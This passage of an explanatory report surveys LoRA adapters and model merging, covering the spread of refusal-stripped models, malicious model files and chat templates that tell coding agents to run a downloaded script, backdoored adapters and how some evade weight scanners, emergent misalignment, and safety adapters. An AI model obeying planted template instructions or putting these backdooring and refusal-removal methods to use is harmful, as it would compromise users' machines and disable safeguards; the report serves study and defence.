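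This count of merges is probably too low. 10a Labs found models mostly by searching for keywords and by listing everything from accounts known for such models. A keyword search would miss a merge, such as one for writing stories, that has an altered parent but an ordinary name. The researchers also could not identify the original base model for 777 repositories, mostly repackaged copies of models with invented names.

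A single altered model can spread widely through other people's copies. The company Venice.ai commissioned one from the maker of Dolphin, a family of altered models, who built it from Mistral Small, a French model with 24 billion weights. Volunteers then published 73 repackaged copies, and 77 GitHub projects used either that model or Venice's online service. A person who installs one of those projects may run a model that Mistral released, Dolphin's maker altered, and an unrelated volunteer repackaged. The original models averaged about 2.4 compressed copies each. One account's 192 models had about 1,800 copies made by others.

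10a Labs concludes that removing an original model does little to reduce its availability. That seems right for popular models, but three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. One of the three, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its files. Action against a few such accounts would remove far more files than action against the makers of the originals, who number more than a thousand, 61% of them with only one published model. However, other volunteers could replace those accounts, since compressing a model takes little skill.

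The number of new altered models has also grown, from about 89 a month to about 338 a month after a tool that automates the work appeared in November 2025. 10a Labs classified a quarter of the GitHub projects as explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or for writing malware. The largest group (37%) was general chatbots, which people may want for legitimate reasons, including frustration with models that refuse harmless questions.

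### Separate adapters return in 2026

Merging fixes the mixture in advance, a drawback when a program needs different skills at different moments. For this reason, some developers went back to keeping language adapters separate in 2026. Examples include Hugging Face's harness adapters for Qwen3.8-27B and an experiment in which an AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps using tools, chose its own adapters as it worked.

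Ge (2026), in *Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)*, invented two languages that no model could have learned beforehand. "Fauxjson" is the data format JSON with its symbols swapped, and "Fauxthon" is the programming language Python with its keywords and symbols swapped. Ge trained one LoRA for each language on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an Alibaba model with 35 billion weights, and a third on both.

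In each task, the agent had to convert a file into JSON or Fauxjson, then write a program in Python or Fauxthon to process it. There were 50 tasks for each of the four combinations.

| Set-up | Passed, of 200 tasks | Passed, of the 50 needing both invented languages |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no adapter | 64 | 0 |
| One adapter trained on both languages | 0 | 0 |
| Passing work to specialist helper models | 59 | 0 |
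| Fixed rule that picks the adapter by file type | 101 | 8 |
| The agent chooses the adapter | 116 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, a larger model from Anthropic | 75 | 2 |

The adapter trained on both languages failed every agent task, although it had scored best on each language in separate tests. It passed 44 of 50 Fauxjson translations, compared with 23 for the specialist adapter. It failed as an agent because training had damaged its ordinary JSON and Python, which the agent also needed. Its score on a standard Python programming test fell to 3.7%. The agent that switched adapters kept nearly all of the base model's general ability because it could return to the plain base between steps.

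The agent passed 37 tasks that combined Fauxjson with Python, while the fixed rule passed 18. The agent had found that the Fauxjson adapter also helped it write the Python programs for those tasks. It did worse than the rule on tasks that needed both invented languages, passing four of 50. Its results on the two languages separately would predict about 22 passes, so choosing the right adapter at each step remains a weak point.

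Ge used one base model, two adapters and one training run, and the invented languages are very unlike real work. The adapter trained on both languages is not a merge, so the experiment doesn't directly compare switching between adapters with averaging them. But it shows that a skill can work well in a separate adapter and do serious harm when always switched on, which is a risk of merging any specialised adapter into a general model.

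Companies that run models for many customers have another reason to keep adapters separate. Ge trained the adapters on Tinker, a service from the AI company Thinking Machines that fine-tunes open models for its customers with LoRA. Such a service can use one copy of a base model for many customers' adapters. A hobbyist who runs one model at home saves nothing this way, so merging is reasonable.

The adapters on such services mostly stay with the customers who paid for them. Ge's set of adapters and Hugging Face's each came from one team that made them for a single known base model. Their success therefore doesn't make a stranger's adapter any easier to use.

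## Backdoored adapters and other hidden behaviour

A stranger's adapter may also do something that its page doesn't mention. Opening the file may run a program on the user's computer, or the file may hold only numbers that make the model misbehave once the user adds them to it. A safer file format removes most of the first danger but doesn't prevent the second.

### Files that run code

Many older model files use *pickle*, Python's usual format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and those instructions can start other programs. Loading the weights therefore runs any code the uploader put in the file.

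In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two models of this kind on Hugging Face, whose scanner had not marked them as unsafe. According to *nullifAI*, a page in the software foundation CNCF's list of attacks, they contained a *reverse shell*, which connects the victim's computer to the attacker's so that the attacker can run commands on it. The pickle files were broken, but Python runs their instructions in order, so the malicious ones could run before loading failed. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of the report, and the scanner can now detect threats in broken files. ReversingLabs thought the uploads looked more like a test of the technique than a serious attempt to attack anyone.

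Newer formats such as safetensors, now common for adapters, store only numbers with their names and shapes, so loading such a file runs no code from it. But the repository can also contain files with code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model that the security company JFrog found in November 2026. Its settings file pointed the loading program to the uploader's Python code. If the user had allowed the repository to run code, the attack began before the program read any weights, so a safe weight format would not have prevented it.

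JFrog had earlier found a pickle model that gave its author control of the user's machine, and JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* calls this a backdoor. A backdoor in a model's weights is instead behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. It runs no code, so a scanner that looks for malicious instructions can't detect it.

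### One malicious adapter, many useful ones

*LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), whose subtitle begins "LoRA Once, Backdoor Everywhere", is the best-known study of backdoors in shared adapters. The researchers argue that few people would download a stranger's complete language model when tested ones are available, but many will try a small adapter that promises better results. The popularity of models altered to stop refusing requests suggests people are less careful with complete models than the researchers assume. But adapters are easier to try, and someone who runs one at home has no company checking the answers.

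Their main finding is that an attacker needs to train the malicious adapter only once and can then add it to many existing adapters by ordinary merging, with no further training and no data from the tasks those adapters perform. Each merged adapter keeps most of its original skill, so people still have a reason to download it.

This works because the hidden behaviour and the useful skill depend largely on different parts of the adapter. The first version of *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports early results from Llama 2 7B. A maths adapter trained to insert "Amazon" into answers about OpenAI did so 92.5% of the time. Deleting one group of the adapter's layers cut that rate to 35%, while its score on a maths test stayed at about 30%.

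The published version uses newer models and more tasks. The hidden behaviours were answering harmful requests, giving negative answers and refusing ordinary requests. The table shows average results for the simpler of the two methods Liu and colleagues recommend. Backdoor success is the share of triggered prompts that produced the hidden behaviour.

| Base model | Test | Useful adapter alone | After merging | Backdoor success |
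|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Everyday reasoning (eight tests) | 87.5% | 84.8% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medical questions | 65.0% | 62.7% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Short Python programs | 43.7% | 34.9% | 99.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Everyday reasoning (eight tests) | 86.2% | 84.4% | 83.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Medical questions | 60.0% | 53.3% | 98.7% |
| Mistral 7B | Short Python programs | 34.3% | 19.7% | 98.5% |

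Nearly all of Llama's drop in reasoning scores after merging came from one kind of useful adapter. The team tested five kinds, which differed in the layers they changed. Four of them averaged 87.1% after merging, only 0.4 points below the 87.5% for useful adapters alone. The fifth, which is uncommon on Hugging Face, scored 75.9%.

On programming, by contrast, the adapter lost a fifth of its score on Llama and more than two-fifths on Mistral. The second recommended method did better on Mistral, with 26.3%, but still lost almost a quarter of its score. *JailbreakLoRA*, a later study of the same threat, also observes that attack success and good performance on several tasks tend to interfere with each other. So "barely changes" fairly describes the reasoning results but not the programming ones. However, a user might not notice even a large loss without comparing the adapter with the original.

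These results are compatible with the poor performance of merged adapters in the LoraHub studies, because a backdoor needs much less from a merge. It only has to link an unusual input to one kind of output, and the model never has to combine the hidden behaviour with the useful skill to answer a question. LoraHub, by contrast, tried to produce an ability that none of its adapters had.

A backdoor can also survive when an unsuspecting user merges the infected adapter with another one. In the early Llama 2 tests, the infected maths adapter still inserted "Amazon" in 80% of the relevant answers after it was merged with a clean programming adapter. The backdoor in an infected programming adapter was more fragile, and its rate fell from 85% to 55% after a merge with a clean maths adapter. When the adapters were moved to Llama-2-chat, a further-trained version of the same base, the rates were 60%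 for maths and 15% for programming.

### A rerun in 2026

The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the LoRATK attack on two smaller models. It measured how often each model refused 99 harmful test prompts before and after the merge, and how well each model answered 3,270 yes-or-no reading questions.

| Base model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Reading score before | Reading score after |
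|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 98–99% | 9–10% | 73.4% | 72.4–72.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0–2% | 4–5% | 72.2% | 72.0–72.1% |

The Qwen result supports the original finding, since refusals collapsed while the reading score fell by one point. The Llama result does not, because the model was already answering almost every harmful prompt before the attack. The survey's formula still gives a success rate of 95% to 96%, since it counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. The low initial refusal rate is odd, because the same model refused 74% and 82% of harmful requests in the survey's other experiments. Either the test prompts or the training of the useful adapter had probably weakened its refusals before the attack began.

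The rerun also doesn't report how often the merged Qwen refused harmful requests without a trigger. It therefore shows that merging removed the model's refusals, but not that this depended on the trigger. If the refusals disappeared with or without the trigger, a few simple tests would reveal the problem.

Other attacks in the survey transferred badly to small models. In the original experiments, one backdoor had spread to languages absent from its training data, but it did so in none of the survey's 24 tests. LoRA training failed to implant another backdoor, designed for AI agents, and the researchers had to retrain every weight to reproduce it. A success rate near 100% in one paper may therefore be a poor guide to how well the attack works on a different model.

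### Image adapters

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Customization under Fire*, tested a similar threat to image models, which they call PoisonLoRA. In one version, an ordinary word in a prompt makes the model produce propaganda or an advertisement. In the other, a phrase that only the attacker knows unlocks the ability to make harmful images, such as sexual ones. In both cases, the adapter otherwise produces the images described on its page.

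Chen and colleagues tried this with seven useful adapters on eight base models and generated more than 200,000 images. They also uploaded their adapters to Civitai and Liblib, a similar Chinese site. The attacks worked nearly every time on both sites and almost never triggered by accident. The adapters passed the sites' checks, which cover the sample pictures and descriptions an uploader provides. Neither site had a tool for finding hidden functions in the weights. The team has reported the problem to both sites. In a separate laboratory study, *When LoRA Betrays*, another backdoor for image adapters succeeded 99.8% of the time.

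The most worrying result is that the hidden behaviour survived more than five rounds of merging. If each round were an equal average with a clean model, an adapter would have 1/32 of its original strength after five. A backdoor that still works must either have kept much more strength than that or need very little. The file can't copy itself, so Chen and colleagues go too far in comparing the spread to a virus. It spreads only if people choose the adapter, merge it and upload the result. Their experiments show that the behaviour would survive those steps but don't measure how many people would take them.

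### Triggers that work beyond their exact words

A backdoor may respond to more than the phrase its maker used in training. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters for the 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5 to detect *prompt injection*, text written to make an AI system disobey its owner. About 4% of the training examples taught the adapter to label an attack as harmless whenever the text began by citing a particular section of one RFC, a numbered document that defines an internet standard. The adapter still classified 95% of ordinary texts correctly, but it let through every attack that began with the citation.

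Lelle then tried 42 other openings. Citations of other RFCs triggered the hidden behaviour 96% of the time on average, although none were in the adapter's training data. Similarly structured citations from other standards bodies triggered it only 17% of the time. The model had apparently linked the behaviour to the letters "RFC" rather than to the general form of a citation.

The result depended on the model and the trigger. Llama 3.2 1B learned to respond to the first word of the same phrase, "per". Openings that began with "per" worked 90% of the time, even when the rest was random, compared with 5% for other openings. A different trigger, a fake administrator's command, still worked with small changes of wording, but no other kind of opening worked.

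Someone testing an adapter for a backdoor doesn't need to guess the exact trigger phrase, since a similar one may be enough to set it off. But nobody can tell in advance which feature of the phrase the model has learned, so no general-purpose list of test phrases is sure to include one that is similar enough.

### Scanning the weights

One way to look for a backdoor is to examine the adapter's weights without running the model. This is fast enough to use on every upload to a hub and doesn't require knowing the trigger.

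Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, start from the idea that a simple rule, such as "reply HACKED when you see this word", needs only a few directions in the weights. Like SCOPE, they work from the strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on of the directions in an adapter's change to a layer, listed from strongest to weakest. One of their measures is the share of the total that belongs to the strongest direction:

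E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

E is 0.75 if the strengths are 6, 1 and 1, and 0.375 if they are 3, 3 and 2. A high value suggests that one simple rule dominates the adapter. E alone is only a moderately good indicator, so the detector combines it with four other measures, such as the total size of the change, for four matrices in one layer.

The team trained a separate detector for each of three model families, on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. The detectors made no errors on 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters per family. The test conditions were favourable, because the researchers made all the adapters themselves, used two kinds of trigger, and assumed an attacker who was not trying to avoid the detector. The detectors also read only some of the matrices that an adapter can change, so they would miss a backdoor confined to the others.

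Fifty clean adapters are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. Even if the detector wrongly flagged 5% of clean adapters, it would still get all 50 right about one time in 13. On a hub with 100,000 adapters, of which ten have backdoors, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 1,000 clean files. About 99% of its warnings would be wrong, even if it caught all ten backdoors.

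Lelle's weight scan shows how easily such a detector can fail on another model. It measures how unevenly an adapter's changes are spread over the matrices it modifies. The scan perfectly separated poisoned from clean adapters in a set of 34 for the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen. On the 7-billion-weight version, its score fell to 0.65, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, because the random starting point of training affected the measure more than the poisoned examples did. The cut-off also depended on the adapter's rank. The one chosen for rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged all the clean ones at rank 32. This can be fixed because every adapter's settings file gives its rank.

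### An attack that a weight scanner missed entirely

PEFTGuard, another weight scanner, is a classifier trained on clean and poisoned adapters. Li and colleagues report that it was almost perfect on its developers' own collection of 13,300 adapters. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) then tested it against an attack that blends a poisoned adapter into a clean one to make the hidden behaviour hard to detect in the weights. The same study also tested LLMScan, which runs the model and looks for unusual patterns in its internal calculations.

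| Attacked adapter | Poisoned versions PEFTGuard caught | Poisoned versions LLMScan caught | Clean versions LLMScan wrongly flagged | Hidden behaviour without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyLLM | 0% | 72% | 7% | 7% |
| AlpacaLlama | 0% | 22% | 4% | 35% |
| PII-Masker | 0% | 89% | 14% | 18% |
| ChatDoctor | 0% | 25% | 1% | 34% |

PEFTGuard labelled every adapter clean, including the backdoored ones, so its correct results on clean adapters are not evidence that it can detect backdoors. LLMScan did fairly well on SafetyLLM and PII-Masker, where the trigger was a particular sentence, but badly on AlpacaLlama and ChatDoctor, where the trigger was a topic that people might raise in ordinary conversation.

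The attack's weakness, shown in the last column, is that the adapters often misbehaved when no trigger was present. The two with topic triggers did so in about a third of cases. Users would have a good chance of noticing this if the hidden behaviour was obvious. Hiding a backdoor from a weight scanner may therefore make it easier to find by using the adapter. The attack also succeeded in 67% to 82% of cases with a trigger, less often than LoRATK's.

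### Testing behaviour

The other approach is to run the adapter on many inputs and look for odd results. Lelle's version puts various phrases in front of texts that the adapter should classify as attacks. It then checks how often the phrases change the answers overall, and whether one phrase changes them much more than the others.

When the set included phrases similar to the trigger, this test separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly. Without similar phrases, it caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters and flagged no clean ones. Lelle measured these rates on the same 34 adapters used to set the cut-offs, so they are probably optimistic. The cut-offs also worked without adjustment on the larger Qwen and on Llama, which is stronger evidence. The weight scan could not do this. Together, the two methods caught every poisoned adapter in the original set of adapters.

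This test was easier than most because Lelle's adapters give one of two answers, which makes a wrong answer obvious. A story-writing adapter has no fixed correct answer, and a tester who doesn't know the hidden behaviour may not recognise it. The check for one unusually effective phrase also failed to detect the fake administrator's command when none of the test phrases resembled it.

*LoRAScan* (2026) describes a method that monitors an adapter's internal values during use and flags prompts that cause unusual spikes. A user who doesn't fully trust an adapter can then block those prompts and keep using the adapter. The method doesn't require known triggers or a collection of poisoned adapters.

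### Has anyone found one in use?

Researchers made every backdoored adapter described so far, including those that Chen and colleagues uploaded to Civitai and Liblib. There appears to be no confirmed public case in which someone other than a researcher planted a backdoor in an adapter's weights and unsuspecting users then ran the adapter.

The closest case is a group of five malicious language models that came to light in November 2026. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found the five, which had 2,428 downloads between them. They were complete models in the GGUF format, advertised as "uncensored". The attack worked through each file's *chat template*, a short script that arranges each prompt before the model reads it, and not through the weights. ThreatRoundup's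 *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that two of the files had a Windows remote-control program attached after the weights. On 26 November the uploader changed the template so that the model began every reply with a command to unpack and run the program. The templates of the other three told AI coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is".

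Copies downloaded before 26 November contained the program but not the command, so someone who checked the template that month could have approved a file that later became dangerous. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), but one of the files was still available from Ollama, where its page showed 173 downloads.

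The rate of five in 3.27 million, or about one in 650,000, doesn't include backdoors in weights, because a search for attached programs and altered templates can't find them. The lack of known cases could mean that adapters with such backdoors are very rare or that nobody has a reliable way to recognise them.

There are reasons to think backdoored adapters are rare. A hidden program gives an attacker control of a computer, while a backdoored adapter only produces bad output, and only if the victim loads it on a suitable base model and the trigger appears. Most adapters attract few users, and many public ones don't match the base model people expect. A 96% success rate in the laboratory applies only after all those conditions have been met. It doesn't show how often that happens or how many backdoored adapters exist.

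If the trigger is a secret phrase, ordinary users will almost never type it, so the attacker has to get it into something the model reads, such as an email. An adapter that checks incoming text, like Lelle's, would therefore be a tempting target. If the trigger is a politician's name or a common object, users will supply it themselves, but they are also more likely to notice a pattern and complain. Attackers may have more incentive to plant backdoors as more people let language models run commands on their computers, because a backdoored model could then do much more than produce bad text.

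### Bad traits that nobody planted

An adapter can also change a model in ways that its maker didn't intend. Researchers call one form of this *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on subjects that the examples didn't cover.

In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the harmful examples used to train rank-32 adapters were 1,247 pieces of bad medical advice. The training settings matched those in 2025 work by Turner and colleagues so that the results could be compared. The adapted models also gave harmful answers to questions about relationships, gender roles and politics. This may be because a general tendency to give bad advice requires a simpler change to the weights than a long list of wrong medical facts, and a low-rank adapter has room for only simple changes.

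A careless maker could release an adapter with hidden behaviour without knowing it. Someone might collect medical answers from an unreliable forum, train an adapter on them and accurately describe it as a medical adapter. Neither the maker nor the users would have much reason to ask it about politics, so they could miss any change in its political answers.

An adapter can also remove most of the base model's refusals. Li and colleagues trained LoRAs on 5,000 examples, 250 of which answered harmful requests. Llama 3.2 3B went from refusing 82% of harmful requests to refusing 4%, and Qwen3-4B went from 100% to 6%. After training on 5,000 harmless examples instead, the models refused 95% and 99%, so the harmful 5% of the data caused the drop. The survey presents the mixture as an attack, but someone who gathered examples from the internet without checking them could publish a similar adapter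 by accident.

Because these traits have no trigger, ordinary questions can reveal them, but only if the tester asks enough questions on subjects outside the adapter's purpose. If an adapter gives a harmful answer 2% of the time, the chance of seeing none in n answers is 0.98ⁿ. Someone trying out a new adapter at home may ask ten questions, which leaves an 82% chance of seeing no harmful answers. That chance falls to 13% after a hundred answers and about 2% after two hundred. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) collected 960 answers from each model, four for each of 240 questions.

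The same study tested whether later training can undo the damage. The researchers merged each misaligned adapter into its base model, attached a new adapter and trained it on good examples. Something similar could happen by chance on a hub if somebody fine-tuned a merged model without knowing what an earlier contributor had put into it. But that person would probably choose examples for another purpose, such as writing stories, rather than to correct a fault they hadn't noticed.

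## Adapters that add safeguards

A *safety adapter* is meant to add a safeguard to a model, such as detecting harmful requests, refusing them or suppressing a kind of image. Its file is as small as any other LoRA's and as easy to post on a hub, but it often protects people other than the person who loads it.

### Turning a chat model into a detector

Many companies that offer a chatbot also run a *guard model*, a second language model that labels each message safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard 3 is one example. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes its main version as a further-trained Llama 3.1 8B, so it takes up about 16 gigabytes on top of the chatbot, which is too much for a phone.

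Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-Guard*, found a way to do without the second model. Their team at Samsung trained a LoRA that makes the chatbot act as its own guard:

chat output = h₁(f(x))

guard output = h₂(f′(x))

Here x is the text, f is the chat model up to its last layer, and f′ is the same model with the adapter switched on. The usual last layer, h₁, predicts the next word. The new one, h₂, produces one number for safe or unsafe and one for each of 14 kinds of harm. The program switches the adapter on to check a message and off to write an answer. The adapter stays separate from the model's weights, so the answers are exactly those of the original chatbot. Each check requires an extra pass through the model.

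For Llama 3.1 8B, the adapter and the new layer have 10 million parameters, compared with 8 billion for a separate guard. Elesedy and colleagues trained the adapter and layer on BeaverTails, about 30,000 questions and answers that paid workers had labelled for harm. They tested them on held-out BeaverTails examples and on two datasets not used in training.

| Test set | System | Harmful texts caught | Harmless texts flagged |
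|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | LoRA-Guard | 88% | 15% |
| BeaverTails | Llama Guard 3 8B | 52% | 3% |
| OpenAI Moderation | LoRA-Guard | 56% | 51% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Llama Guard 3 8B | 79% | 17% |
| ToxicChat | LoRA-Guard | 41% | 5% |
| ToxicChat | Llama Guard 3 8B | 21% | 2% |

On text like its training data, LoRA-Guard caught far more harmful content than the large guard but raised five times as many false alarms. It was clearly worse on OpenAI's collection, though its reported 51% false-alarm rate there may be a mistake. Elesedy and colleagues also report that 83% of the texts LoRA-Guard flagged in that collection were harmful, which implies a rate nearer 18% if both systems saw the same prompts. Neither system did well on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with an online chatbot. LoRA-Guard also has a fixed list of harms, so a company with different rules would have to retrain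 it.

Later work takes a similar approach. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* reports that small adapters that use a model's internal representations detect hate speech and unsafe messages better than separate guard models of similar size. In *Gamma-Guard*, Lv, Zhao and colleagues add small layers to an existing guard model to make it harder to fool.

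Other adapters change which rules a guard applies. Nvidia's Aegis adapters, described in *AEGIS* (2024), come in strict and permissive versions and adapt Llama Guard to a different list of harms, using 11,000 training examples. Adapting a guard can also break it. Jha's Hugging Face model page, *guard-lora-t1c-mlp*, describes an adapter that made a small Qwen guard lose one of its output classes. Training only one type of layer was enough to cause this.

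### Erasing a concept from an image model

A safety adapter for an image model usually removes something from the pictures. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, call theirs a *semi-permeable membrane* (SPM), because it is meant to block one concept and let everything else through. It changes a layer's output as follows:

y = Wx + (v·x)u

The list v has as many numbers as the input x, so v·x is a single number, which measures how strongly the input resembles the unwanted concept. The adapter multiplies the fixed list u by this number and adds the result to the output as a correction. If v is (1, 0) and u is (−2, 0), an input of (3, 1) produces a correction of (−6, 0), while an input of (0, 4) produces none. This is a LoRA of rank 1, the smallest possible, and the file for Stable Diffusion 1.4 is 1.7 megabytes.

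Training an SPM needs no pictures. An image model draws by repeatedly predicting the noise in a picture and removing some of it. Let T be the original model's prediction for the unwanted concept, such as the cartoon dog Snoopy, and S its prediction for a stand-in concept that the trainer chooses. Training pushes the "Snoopy" prediction of the model with the SPM attached towards S − η(T − S), where η sets how far the target lies beyond S, in the direction away from T. If T is 5, S is 3 and η is 1, the target is 1. Training also penalises changes to the predictions for other concepts, especially unrelated ones.

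When generating a picture, the program also adjusts the SPM's strength to the prompt. It uses either the overall similarity between the prompt and the concept or the share of the concept's name that appears in the prompt, whichever is higher. A long description ending "in the style of Van Gogh" has a similarity of only 0.46 to "Van Gogh", but it contains the whole name, so an SPM against Van Gogh's style works at full strength.

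To compare SPM with ESD, an earlier method that retrains part of the model, Lyu and colleagues erased Snoopy and then generated 800 pictures of each concept. The last two columns show how much pictures of other subjects differ from the original model's, with lower numbers meaning less change.

| Method | Snoopy pictures that a classifier took for the stand-in | Change in Mickey Mouse | Change in dogs |
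|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 20% | 28 | 10 |
| ESD | 78% | 129 | 46 |

SPM did much less damage to other subjects, but it also erased less. Lyu and colleagues consider the erasure sufficient, citing sample pictures, but the classifier still rated four out of five pictures as more like Snoopy than like the stand-in.

SPM did better against nudity. Lyu and colleagues ran 4,703 risky prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.4, and a detector counted 1,509 exposed body parts in the images. The nudity SPM cut the count by 85%, to roughly 220. Switching to Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered images, cut it by less than 30%. Later methods, such as the one in *Localized Concept Erasure for Text to Image Diffusion Models* (2025), are designed to change only the part of a picture that shows the concept.

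An SPM can also move between related models. Lyu and colleagues trained SPMs on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and attached them, without retraining, to version 1.5 and three community checkpoints, ChilloutMix, Realistic Vision and DreamShaper. The erased characters also disappeared from those models' sample pictures. This transfer is unsurprising because the models all share one architecture, which is also why ordinary 1.5 adapters transfer between them. SDXL has a different architecture and would need its own SPMs.

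Civitai says in its public code repository that it uses SPMs on its image generator to block child sexual abuse material and what it calls "Toxic Mature Content". It trains one SPM for each concept and merges them into a single file, and the repository includes settings for Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Pony. Because the merged file can't have a separate strength for each concept, users' ordinary pictures may change more than they did in Lyu and colleagues' tests. Civitai gives no figures for how much its version blocks.

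### Editing an adapter before others download it

An SPM protects only pictures made with it attached. Chen and colleagues, the team behind LoRAShield, tried to put the safeguard inside the adapter people want. Suppose a woman uploads an adapter of her own face for use in portraits. Anyone who downloads it can also use it to make violent or sexual pictures of her. With LoRAShield, she tells the hub which concepts to block, and the hub edits her file before publishing it:

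1. A language model lists five synonyms of the blocked concept and five opposites. If there are no opposites, an empty prompt takes their place.
2. For each layer that reads the prompt, the software multiplies out the adapter's two matrices to get the full change, BA.
3. It alters that change until the words for the blocked concept produce the same output as the opposites. A penalty keeps the new version close to the old one.
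4. At each of ten steps, it first shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would most weaken the block, then corrects for that. This is meant to make the block hold for wordings that are not on the list.
5. It compresses the result back to the original rank, so the file stays the same size.

Suppose a layer has weights W = (2, 1) and an adapter adds (1, 0). If the blocked word is the input (1, 0) and its opposite is (0, 1), the outputs are 3 and 1. Changing the adapter to (−1, 0) makes the total weights (1, 1), so both words give 1. The edited adapter removes its own contribution and also cancels part of the base model's. At half strength, the total weights are (1.5, 1), so the blocked word gives 1.5 and some of the concept returns. Chen and colleagues found that nudity stayed rare at strengths of 0.4 and above. Below that, the adapter's own subject also fades, which gives an abuser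 a reason not to go lower.

In tests of two style adapters on three base models, with prompts asking for nudity each time, the detector's average nudity score ranged from 0.28 to 0.74 with the original adapters and from 0.02 to 0.13 with the edited ones. Editing took about 14 seconds per adapter. Civitai grew by roughly 370 files a day between December 2023 and the start of 2025, so a single data-centre graphics card could have edited every new upload in about an hour and a half a day.

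The edit changed ordinary pictures only modestly, and they matched their prompts almost as well as before. Chen and colleagues also report that the edit altered the pictures less than a new random starting point would have. This is a weak test, since a new starting point gives a different picture, and the edited cat adapter failed it on one of their two measures for all three base models.

The tests are weakest on the most common abuse, sexual pictures of real people. For the adapters of a cat and of Donald Trump, the blocked concept was "bloody". The only test of sexual pictures of a real person used one Civitai adapter of an actress, and Chen and colleagues give no numbers for it. Their test of stacking is also less demanding than it looks. They combined the edited style adapter with five popular LoRAs, and nudity stayed rare. But with four of those LoRAs, nudity was already fairly uncommon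 before the edit, at 0.06 to 0.22. The one impressive result was with a LoRA for removing clothes, where the score fell from 0.70 to 0.08.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a determined abuser could generate pictures with the protected adapter and train a new one on them. For a face, this is easy, because the protected adapter will readily produce the 20 or so harmless portraits needed for training. Editing an adapter also doesn't change the copies that people have already downloaded. Editing would mostly stop people who load a file and type a prompt, but they are the large majority, since far more people download likeness adapters than make them.

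### Merging and further training

A safeguard in a model's main weights, such as a habit of refusing harmful requests, can also weaken as people share and rework the model. Averaging the model equally with one that lacks the habit leaves the habit at half strength. In a 2024 paper subtitled "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", Hammoud and colleagues tested several popular merging methods and found that the merged models picked up misaligned behaviour from the original models along with their skills. To fix this, the team treated safety as another skill, generating examples of safe answers and using them to tune the merging method's settings.

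Merging two models trained for safety can also damage one of their safety skills. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of the 1-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3. One copy learned to refuse requests disguised to get past its safeguards, and the other learned to grade how harmful a request is. With each of four merging methods, the merged model still refused 81% to 85% of the disguised requests, but its grading accuracy fell to 12.9% or less.

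The two sets of weight changes hardly overlapped. Their cosine similarity, which is 0 for changes at right angles and 1 for changes in the same direction, was 0.011. Choudhary and colleagues attribute the result to the difference in size between the two sets. Training for refusals had changed every layer more, so merging methods that favour larger changes kept the refusals and lost the grading. The merged model is safe in a crude way, since a system that refuses everything also scores well on refusals. The study covers one small model, but it shows why a single safety score can be misleading after a merge.

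Some people merge a chat model with the base model it came from to undo side effects of its training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested this on Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Safety scores on a test of toxic text fell to about the base models' level, 43% to 60%, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed. The paper argues that such merges add no new risk because anyone can already download the base model. That is reasonable when the concern is criminals choosing a tool, but less so when someone installs a merged chatbot and expects it to behave like the original. The argument also doesn't apply to merges with models altered to stop refusing.

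Further training is the other common way to lose a safeguard. Farn, Su and colleagues note in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* that training for an ordinary task often makes a model less safe. The damage depends on the data. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a few hundred harmful examples did far more damage than thousands of harmless ones.

Merging can also repair this damage. Farn and colleagues average the model's weights from before and after the new training, which restores some of the lost safety without any safety data. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, mix the changes from safety training into medical and financial models, making them safer while keeping them useful. LED-Merging, one of several methods covered in *Model Merging in the Era of Large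 Language Models* (2026), identifies the neurons that matter most to safety and to the skill, and keeps the two sets of changes separate.

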